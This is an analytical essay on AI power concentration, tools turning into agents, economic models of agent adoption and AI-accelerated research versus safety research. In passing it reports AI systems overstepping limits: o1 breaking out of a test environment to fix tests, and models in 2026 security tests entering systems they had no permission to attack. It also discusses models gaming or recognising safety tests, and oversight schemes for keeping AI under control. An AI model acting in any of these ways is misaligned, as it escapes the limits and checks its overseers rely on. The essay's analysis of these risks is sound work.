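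The argument for wide access to AI is strong when someone's power depends on a secret or an exclusive tool. If journalists, opposition parties and small firms have AI as good as the president's, they can check his claims, find harmful provisions hidden in a new law and organise faster.

But two people with the same model don't necessarily have the same power. One may pay for a monthly subscription while the other owns a data centre and can run a million copies. In the programming studies, the same tools added far more output for the busiest developers than for the least active ones. A small group can also act quickly, while the majority has to agree on what to do first. And unless people have models they can run themselves, they keep access only as long as companies want to provide it.

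### How many people should have the most capable tools?

Wide access to AI spreads its power among more people, including those who want to do harm. Restricting a dangerous model to a few users reduces misuse but gives those users an advantage over everyone else.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let *n* be the number of independent groups with access, *m* the yearly chance that any one of them causes a disaster through misuse, and *c* the yearly chance that a group with sole access seizes power. Suppose the danger of a takeover falls in proportion to the number of rivals. As long as the risks are small,

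total risk ≈ m × n + c ÷ n

If *m* is one in a million and *c* is 1 per cent, the yearly risks are:

| Groups with access | Misuse | Takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% | About 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001% | About 1% |

The total risk is lowest when *n* is the square root of *c* ÷ *m*, which here is 100. If the tool were 100 times as dangerous in the wrong hands, the best *n* would fall to 10 and the lowest risk would rise to 0.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes the two disasters are equally bad, but it shows why the best policy may differ by ability. Very few people should have AI that can design a new disease, even though almost everyone should have AI that helps with spreadsheets.

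The groups also have to be independent. A hundred government departments that all answer to one president would count as a single group in a crisis.

Armies have long divided their forces so that no general can seize power alone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control over AI works only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering that control. Suppose a country has three ways to stop a rogue military AI. A court can order its operator to shut it down, generals can cancel its access codes, and engineers can cut its power. If the same company runs the court's network, the code system and the power controls, it can block all three. Mathematicians call a group that can block an essential part of every route a "hitting set". The country has less protection if the hitting set is smaller or its members are friendlier with one another.

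Several proposals try to limit misuse and concentration together:

| Proposal | How it limits misuse | How it limits concentration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give defenders access first, as in Project Glasswing | Defenders can make repairs before attackers get the tool | The head start ends once others catch up | The company chooses the defenders |
| Release a public version with dangerous uses blocked | Most attackers can't get the riskiest help | The public gets most of the benefits | A few users still get more than everyone else |
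| Keep access narrow but divide control | Few people can use the tool | Outsiders monitor its use and check for secret loyalties | The overseers may be allies, or a leader may remove them |
| Open access and prepare for attacks | Society can withstand more of them | Nobody has exclusive access | Preparations take years, and governments have been reluctant to pay |

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post on Glasswing by a newcomer to the subject, approves of giving defenders a head start. It objects that a private company decided who could protect themselves, with no agreed criteria or democratic oversight. Public rules about who qualifies would help, and wouldn't require giving the model to anyone dangerous. They would also shift some power to whichever government wrote them.

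Checks for secret loyalties look like the best option in the table, because they would help however many people get access. Davidson and colleagues also recommend more openness about what the leading systems can do and better security against insider tampering. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They expect usage limits that developers build into the software to be harder to remove, since no one person can remove them. But those limits depend on developers being free to set them, and in the Pentagon dispute the government treated Anthropic's influence over its own models as the danger.

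## Can AI tools stay tools, or do they turn into autonomous agents?

Nearly all the studies of productivity, decisions and learning measured people who were still in charge of the AI. Their results are a fair guide to the future if people stay in charge. But if AI tools develop into agents that work without people, the tools' good record is weak evidence about the agents, just as a learner driver's clean record with an instructor in the car is weak evidence about how she will drive alone.

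### Why competition favours agents

Gwern expects people to keep turning tools into agents, partly because waiting for a person costs more as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a reply to a customer, and a worker takes one minute to check it. Then the AI gets ten times faster, and later a hundred times faster:

| Time the AI takes | Time the worker takes | Speed gained by removing the worker |
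|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 1.1 times as fast |
| 54 seconds | 1 minute | 2.1 times as fast |
| 5.4 seconds | 1 minute | 12 times as fast |

The worker does the same job in every row, but by the last row she causes nearly all the delay. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, better software can never make the firm more than twice as fast. At some point the firm might prefer an automatic checker that misses more mistakes, because it is faster.

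This pressure is weaker when another step in the process takes longer than the person does. A hospital gains little from approving a prescription in five seconds if the pharmacy takes an hour to fill it. But people usually want a result rather than advice about how to get it. As Gwern points out, people ask Google Maps for directions because they want to get somewhere.

Gwern also argues that the ability to act makes an AI more intelligent, so tools would fall behind even at giving advice. "Acting" includes choosing which data to learn from, how long to think about a hard question and when to look something up. Suppose an AI has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need roughly a thousand test results from random temperatures, but only ten if it could choose each temperature, because each test would halve the remaining range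 (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

A shorter version of the argument is that an agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This is true only if the agent knows when not to act. The argument also concerns ability rather than safety, and a buyer might sensibly choose a slightly less capable adviser because it can't spend her money.

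An AI tool might even recommend that it be made an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* imagines someone asking an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The AI could suggest this without wanting power, because it might just be good advice.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents will specialise. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but argues that most of a language model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of data, which doesn't involve acting in the world. He calls the part of the model that learns this way an "intelligence forklift". He estimated that it accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation in GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and that a light adapter on top turned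 it into a useful chatbot.

This is a good answer to the claim that only agents can be intelligent, but it offers less reassurance that tools will stay tools, because a light adapter is also cheap. If the prediction stage costs $100 million, an adapter in the same proportion costs about $100,000, and anyone with a copy of the model could add their own. Developers have also since put much more of their training into rewarding models for completing tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, even if their developers would prefer otherwise. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

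### What happened to chess partnerships

Chess shows how a partnership between people and AI tools can end. In "advanced chess", each player uses a computer. As Gwern describes it, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't even grandmasters were leaving most of the play to the programs and choosing among the suggested moves. Their choices still helped a great deal. From around 2007, though, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. People now mostly prepare opening moves for the program to use.

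The chess player was in the same position as the person who checked an AI's 1,000 answers. As the program improved, it made fewer bad moves for her to correct, and in about ten years she went from leading the partnership to being its weak point.

Chess has fixed rules, a clear winner and a single agreed aim, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A doctor, by contrast, can't replay a patient's illness, and a patient who prefers a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital isn't making a mistake that better software would fix. So chess is a fairly good guide to work that consists of finding the best way to reach an agreed goal, but a poor guide to choosing the goal. People would still have the important job of choosing goals. But if that is all they do, the work has been automated, and they are in the same position as the person who set the conditions for Ashby's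 economic machine and then left it to run.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

If people kept AI as a tool, they would give up whatever agents could add to the economy. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much that might be by comparing two hypothetical versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can make more of them by buying more computers.

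The difference comes down to who counts as a worker:

Tool World output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + wN))^0.65

*K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of *w* people, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. If there were as many agents as people and each did one person's work, output would rise by 57 per cent even without new inventions (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57).

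New inventions raise productivity (*A*), and agents can work on inventions too. In Tool World, people do all the research, and AI makes each researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive.

Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's inputs, and Sytsma labels several "pure speculation". The report therefore runs the model 1,000 times, each time picking the uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

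| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large, according to the report's key findings and results section, though the summary's opening paragraph gives "three times" and the preface "nearly four times". Tool World did slightly better in about 2 per cent of runs, when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

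The figure of 3.6 makes the typical result look bigger than it is. An economy that grew at 5.8 per cent for 20 years would end up only about 2.1 times as large as one that grew at 2 per cent. The average is higher because in a few runs growth explodes and Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer. At the median growth rates, Agent World ends up about 65 per cent larger.

Sytsma acknowledges how much the assumptions matter. The model assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, so Agent World gets the benefits of agents without accidents, sabotage or shutdowns. The number of people also limits Tool World by definition. In the model's American projections, the population grows by only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year, whereas agents can multiply as fast as firms buy computers.

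Tool World is also a very pessimistic picture of tools. In it, AI helps only researchers, so an assistant that makes nurses, accountants or support workers faster adds nothing directly. After 20 years, AI has made the economy 3 per cent larger, which is close to the 2.8 per cent of working hours that Danish chatbot users said they were already saving. If everyone in Tool World also got the 15 per cent gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer support, the typical gap with Agent World would shrink from about 65 per cent to about 44 per cent. It would shrink less if people in Agent World got that gain too.

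Agent World errs in the other direction by treating agents as perfect substitutes for people, so no job ever has to wait for a person. But Demirer and colleagues estimated that in software, extra code was of little use without more human work at the later stages. Sytsma accepts that growth would probably be much lower if human work and AI depended on each other.

So the model works better as an upper limit on what agents could add than as a forecast. Even at that limit, people would lose less by giving up agents than one might expect. Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would need to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP to justify giving up agents until 2045, depending on how much people dislike risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

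The model also shows why people might not choose caution. In the median case, if agents can start multiplying themselves a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60 per cent of annual GDP. The largest gains come only when agents make up at least 90 per cent of researchers, while economies where they stay below a quarter grow barely faster than Tool World. A country that introduced agents gradually might therefore see disappointing results and conclude that it needed more of them.

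### Are people already switching to agents?

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 "agent tools" that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. "Tools" here means connectors for agents, not AI that leaves action to people. Some connectors let an agent read data, some help it with analysis, and some let it change things, for example by editing a file, sending an email or paying a bill. Connectors for changing things rose from 27 to 65 per cent of all use over those 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose connectors that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

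Stein estimated use from downloads and couldn't see whether agents used what people had downloaded. About 90 per cent of downloads were for software work, so the trend may not reflect use in hospitals or law firms. An agent that can send an email may still have to ask first, depending on how its owner sets it up. The figures show that agents are gaining the ability to act, but not how often they act without approval.

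Developers are also using AI to build the connectors. They used it for 6 per cent of new connector packages in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026.

The evidence from Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies samples of how people use its Claude models, is more mixed. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"), and as augmentation if the user is learning, checking work or improving something together with Claude. In 2025 it classed 77 per cent of businesses' use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use on its chat website. Use has not simply shifted from augmentation to automation since then. Anthropic (2026) found that automation fell sharply in the programming interface between November 2025 and February 2026. On the website, PPC Land reports, augmentation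 rose slightly, from 52 to 53 per cent of conversations.

The way Anthropic counts tasks may explain part of the fall in automation. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one as a separate task. A long job that an agent did almost alone could then look like a series of small collaborations.

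Still, experience doesn't seem to make people delegate more. People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to go back and forth with it, and much less likely to just give it an order. The two groups may have differed from the start, but this is some evidence that augmentation isn't limited to beginners.

By June, Anthropic (2026) reported that people's sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks done by agents. It rated how much Claude decided for itself from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. For example, the median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products and one human prompt in Claude Code. When both used the same class of model, a gap of 0.26 points remained,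 which suggests that the product around the model explains more of the extra delegation than the model itself does.

Anthropic's experience may show where this leads, though a company that sells agents is hardly typical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's agents were working six hours in sessions with staff for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled. Employees have responded by building systems to monitor the agents. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

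Gwern expects people to give up approving each action under those conditions. The staff are still in charge of the agents, but they can't check everything, and the obvious way to cut the delays is to let the agents ask for approval less often.

### Do agents stay within their instructions?

During security tests in 2026, AI models entered outside organisations' computer systems. They had permission to attack test targets, not other companies, so AI can act beyond its instructions, at least in the sense that matters to most people. The models' owners had lost control of what they were doing, so Andreessen is only half right that AI is code which people own and control.

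The incidents don't show that the models had aims of their own, because a system can do a lot of damage by pursuing its assigned task too single-mindedly or misjudging where the task ends. They also don't show how often such incidents happen, because that would require knowing how many similar tests went smoothly.

They do support the case for tools in one respect. A model that could only display text couldn't have entered anything, however badly it misunderstood its instructions. Someone had given these models the means to act, and limiting their access would have stopped them even though their instructions didn't.

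### Could AI be kept from becoming an agent?

Some researchers want to keep that protection. The best-developed technical plan is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. One part of the system would propose theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Developers would train the system to explain the world rather than to please people or pursue goals, so it should have no reason to mislead its users.

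Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI to guard other AI. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. The threshold would have to be very strict. If it allowed anything with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and agents took a million actions a day, each with a risk just below that, they could still cause about 100 harmful events a day. Estimating the harm from a whole series of actions would be safer but much harder.

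Nobody has shown that such a system can match the best agents, and Gwern's argument about learning is a reason to doubt it. It would also be easy to misuse. Someone could ask it which action would most probably make them rich, have a simple program carry out the answer, and repeat. The design makes safe tools possible, but nothing in it can stop an owner from doing this.

The physicist Max Tegmark puts more weight on law. According to Sytsma's summary, he argues that controllable "Tool AI" could bring huge advances in areas such as medicine and climate without the existential risks of unlimited AI. Companies would have to show that they could control a powerful system before selling it, as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have also proposed that computers should run a powerful AI's code only if it comes with a mathematical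 proof that the code obeys certain rules. A small, simple program can check a proof even if a far more intelligent system wrote it.

AI has made this more practical by becoming very good at proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely alone, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Specifying what to prove is harder. A computer can check the rule "this program never sends data outside the hospital", but nobody knows how to write "this program never harms a patient" with the same precision. The approach therefore works better for enforcing narrow limits on access than for ensuring good behaviour in general.

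Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist, would allow more kinds of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he objects to combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, but accepts systems with only one or two of these traits. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, and a clever chatbot can be general without being autonomous. He would enforce this limit by capping the computing power that companies can use to train and run a model, and by making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three.

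Limits on computing power are practical because few companies can make advanced chips. But a fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve. If they became twice as efficient every year, after five years a company could stay under the cap and still do what once took 32 times as much computing. A cap on training also does little about Barak's light adapter, because someone could take a permitted chatbot, which is already general and intelligent, and add autonomy afterwards with ordinary software. Liability would cover that case better, provided the developer could still pay after a disaster.

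All three proposals have drawbacks. Sytsma's model suggests a generous upper limit on the economic loss if other countries gave up agents too. The main weakness of any national ban is that other countries might keep using agents. The country with the ban could then fall behind a rival whose economy grew several percentage points faster, and it would still be exposed to accidents with the rival's agents. A treaty would help only if governments could check one another's data centres and agree on what counts as an agent, even though the same model can be either a tool or an agent.

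A ban could also miss some of the danger. Gwern notes that when enough drivers follow directions from an app like Google Maps, the standard example of a harmless tool, they change the traffic for everyone and can make it worse. If millions of people act on an AI's advice without thinking about it, limiting the AI to advice doesn't protect them much.

It may be more realistic to require human approval for particular actions than to keep all AI as a tool. A bank can refuse large payments that no person has authorised, whichever model initiated them, and a pharmacy can require a doctor's signature. Stein shows how regulators could track which connectors agents are getting to find where such rules are most urgent. Britain's financial authorities have taken part in a trial of this tracking for connectors that move money, one of the areas where high-stakes actions are growing fast. Approval rules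 would leave most agents unaffected. They would also be easier to enforce, because banks and pharmacies already answer to regulators, but they depend on approvers having enough time to read what they are approving.

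## Does amplifying researchers make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

AI tools can help some researchers build more dangerous AI and others learn to control it. The overall effect depends largely on which kind of research speeds up more.

### A race between safety and capability

Differential progress means advancing the work that reduces a risk faster than the work that increases it. Suppose that, without AI tools, researchers would need 10 years to build a dangerous AI and 12 years to work out how to make it safe. Safety would arrive two years late. Tools could change that in several ways:

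| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Year 10 | Year 12 | Two years late |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | Year 5 | Year 8 | Three years late |
| 2 times | 2 times | Year 5 | Year 6 | One year late |
| 2 times | 3 times | Year 5 | Year 4 | One year early |

In the second row, safety research goes 50 per cent faster and the world is still worse off. More generally, let *C* and *S* be the years that capability and safety would take without tools, and let *c* and *s* be how many times faster the tools make them. Safety arrives first when

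S ÷ s < C ÷ c

With these numbers, tools have to speed up safety research more than 1.2 times as much as capability research. If capability research goes twice as fast, safety research has to go more than 2.4 times as fast.

Doubling the speed of both kinds of research halves the delay, but it doesn't automatically speed up politics. If governments need seven years to agree on rules for dangerous AI, they will be ready if it arrives in ten years but not if it arrives in five. The table also treats the two kinds of research as independent, although some safety work can't start until there is a capable model to study.

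### The older debate about cleverer people

People who feared advanced AI were arguing about this in 2013, when they hoped to amplify researchers through genetics or brain implants. The strongest argument for enhancement was that fairly clever people might build a dangerous AI with enough computing power and trial and error, while only much cleverer people could build a safe one. If so, enhancing people would be worth it even if it sped up work on both kinds of AI. Cleverer people might also see the danger sooner.

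The case against amplifying researchers was that safety research might lack careful philosophical judgement rather than intelligence, and that very intelligent people don't always have such judgement. Enhancement would also spread well beyond safety researchers, and keeping it secret would be very hard. It would speed up science and the economy, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

Benson-Tilsen offers a more general reason to expect extra intelligence to do more good than harm. He thinks people need more understanding to build an AI that benefits humanity than one that wreaks havoc, just as it takes more knowledge to operate on a patient successfully than to cut into one. The difference is greatest when they get only one attempt. Someone trying to build a powerful AI can learn from many failures, but if the first really dangerous AI kills everybody, nobody can learn from it, so people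 trying to build a safe one have to work out how in advance.

This shows that safety needs more ideas, but not that cleverer people would work on it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that many of them might try to make AI more capable instead. He replies that a society that directs its cleverest people to such work has a serious problem, and may need more brainpower to solve it. That could well be true, but these people might build dangerous AI before they solve that problem.

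Optimists also dispute that there will be only one attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain power gradually, with many smaller failures along the way. The break-ins of 2026 were failures that people survived and could study. Pessimists worry that lessons from today's systems may not hold for one that is much cleverer than the people testing it.

The arguments are weaker when the help comes from AI tools, because those tools rely on the same technology that people fear. A better AI research assistant is a more capable AI, whereas a cleverer child adds nothing to what machines can do. Using an existing model for safety research adds little danger, but building a stronger one for that purpose adds a lot, unless somebody was about to build it anyway.

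Benson-Tilsen also hopes that a world with millions of geniuses would be so rich and healthy that few people would want to risk building advanced AI. AI tools will probably have the opposite effect, since a company that cures a disease with AI will find it easier to raise money for its next model. His hope that smarter AI researchers would understand the danger and stop is also hard to apply to AI tools, because a tool can double a researcher's output without improving her judgment about whether to do the work.

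The problem of who gets enhanced does carry over, and it looks worse with AI tools. AI companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. They also run their AIs on vastly more computing power than the public can, according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So the first researchers to be amplified are the ones building the next model, though some of their colleagues work on safety.

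### How much faster AI research has become

The most detailed evidence on capability is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

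The public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The figure may be lower with those models because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate how much the later ones improved.

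METR had other evidence that it found more convincing, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

Cotra (2026) roughly calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress would mean individual researchers have sped up far more than twofold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

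1. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how well the training methods use that power. If each used to contribute half the growth, the methods now have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work.
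3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes more work every month. By now they may need about ten times as much.

Cotra compares a tenfold productivity gain to living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, which is worth more than having nine new colleagues, because colleagues need managing. Anthropic's staff report a similar gain, saying that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. But their reports are weak evidence of a real gain, since the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

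Her second step assumes that extra work can fairly easily make up for a shortage of computing power. If AI research had weak links as severe as those Demirer and colleagues found in software, unlimited extra work would speed up progress by only 26 per cent. The speed could then double only if AI also made better use of the computing power.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. The standard for each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks was the best human attempt, drawn from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results while using experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

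In Cotra's formula, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient would by itself speed up the search for better methods about 1.5 times (√2.3 ≈ 1.5). Researchers would then need about four times as much work, rather than nine, to go three times as fast. This is only an illustration. Experts at a leading AI company may choose experiments better than Jaffe and Sherburn's recruits, in which case they would gain less from the model.

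Alarmingly, the speed-up could feed itself, with better models producing still better ones sooner. Cotra calculates that extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. However, Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. People still do some of the hardest work, and the extrapolation assumes that this won't slow progress.

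Forecasts from before the report are not very reassuring. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised.

### A threshold that Anthropic expects to pass

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a company can reach it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which no Claude model seems close to doing. The second is to make two years' worth of normal progress in one year, if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The second also counts if Anthropic expects this progress but hasn't yet observed it.

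On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covered only that model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

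It makes sense to act on an expected acceleration, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research that caused it is over, and the company may already be using the resulting models to build the next ones. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed such an acceleration in the past only after it happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low.

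Outsiders can't check this expectation. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the expected speed-up, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's report.

Anthropic plans to respond by recording critical development work and having AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI. The filing gives a good reason for this: as Claude does more of the work, the company may lose sight of processes that then become hard for any group of people to understand. But if people rely on one AI to check another, both may miss the same mistakes.

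### AI as a safety researcher

AI can also speed up some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small, openly available models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

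This is a strong result, and a hopeful one for anyone who thought AI could only help build more AI. But the title describes the failures as "well-characterized", which is the main limitation, because someone had already worked out what was going wrong and how to measure it. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, which may be better at hiding what it is doing.

AI models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25, so even the best model may have had little skill.

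In November Sarah Wang tried the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a low score could be bad luck, and people who agree on 77 per cent of cases are an imperfect standard. Still, these models were far ahead of their predecessors on most benchmarks, but there is no sign that their judgement of safety research had improved.

*TASTE* and *TasteVal* have similar names but test different abilities. *TasteVal* gives the model a fixed problem and feedback from each experiment on whether it is getting closer, while *TASTE* tests whether the model can decide what is worth trying before anyone knows how it will turn out.

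### Why judgement speeds up less

An AI can make rapid progress when it gets a quick, reliable score for each attempt. If experts have to interpret each result, they limit the pace of progress, much as human reviewers did in software.

This could speed up capability research more than safety research and leave safety further behind. Suppose AI makes measurable work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up judgement at all. If 56 per cent of capability work is measurable, capability research goes twice as fast. If only 37 per cent of safety work is measurable, safety research goes 1.5 times as fast, and in the example safety arrives three years late instead of two. About 65 per cent of safety work would have to be measurable for safety to arrive first.

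Nobody knows the real percentages, but safety's may well be lower because its results are harder to check. A developer who wants a model to write better programs can run them to see whether they work. A safety researcher wants to know how a model will behave in situations that haven't happened yet, perhaps when it is smarter than its overseers and detects that they can't stop it. She can build a test that resembles such a situation, but a model may behave well in it only because it has recognised the test.

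AI can help once researchers turn a vague worry into a test, and the ten failures show how well this can work. But the agents may improve the score without fixing the problem. If a model scores lower on a test for deception, it may have become more honest, or it may deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. Someone has to work out which, and that takes the kind of judgement that AI has sped up least.

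This is also a reason to be careful with the capability figures. METR measured the acceleration on tasks with fairly clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier speed-up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, and likewise warns that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. If AI research depends heavily on judgement, the acceleration could slow. But some dangerous skills are easy to measure. An attempt to take over a computer either works or doesn't, so AI could become much better at hacking while remaining a poor judge of safety research.

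### Building tools for safety first

One response is to choose which tools to speed up. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, recommends speeding up AI applications that help people forecast dangers, negotiate and do safety research. General progress would probably produce these tools eventually, but having them even slightly sooner could mean that the protection arrives before the danger.

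This is a good idea, though limited, and it doesn't require anyone to agree to slow down. It can also be cheap. If an AI can run a set of experiments for a thirtieth of what experts cost, a small safety group can do research it could never afford before. Some of these tools are already useful, since AI forecasts about as well as the best people do.

It is hard to find tools that help safety more than capability. A good forecasting system would also help an AI company decide what to build next, and an automated researcher that can make a model more honest could probably learn to make it more capable. The best candidates are more specialised tools, such as software that monitors AI agents or checks whether a data centre is complying with a treaty, because they would be much less useful to someone building a stronger model.

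Forecasting and negotiation tools also help only if people act on what they learn. A warning does little good if the company that receives it expects its rivals to carry on regardless.

### Waiting before using the next model

The other response is to slow capability research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Dario Amodei asked the industry to do this on 12 September, while METR was still studying how much his company had sped up. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

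The wait is well targeted because it interrupts the process by which each model speeds up the development of the next. It also gives people time to think, which AI can't easily supply. Experts could use those weeks to study the new model and debate what its test results mean. If safety researchers could also use the model during the wait, they would for once have better tools than their colleagues in capability research.

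But 90 days is short compared with the delays in the example. If tools double the speed of both kinds of research, safety research is one year late, and closing the gap would take about four waits of 90 days. If safety research goes only 1.5 times as fast, the gap is three years and would take about 12 waits to close. These counts hold only if capability research stops completely during each wait. Engineers would presumably keep working with the previous model, and if they went half as fast with it, closing the gap would take twice as many waits.

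A law would also have to define "much stronger", which would give companies a reason to release many small improvements to avoid the wait. Regulators could measure the total improvement from a fixed starting point, but they would need the evaluators inside companies to tell them about models used only internally.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as accepting embedded evaluators but making the rest of these measures depend on the whole industry. He adds that automating AI research is central to the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that waited alone might fall behind without much changing when the first dangerous AI arrives. But this argument is also convenient for a company about to sell shares, and all of its competitors can make it too. A law would solve this within one country,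 though the American government has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

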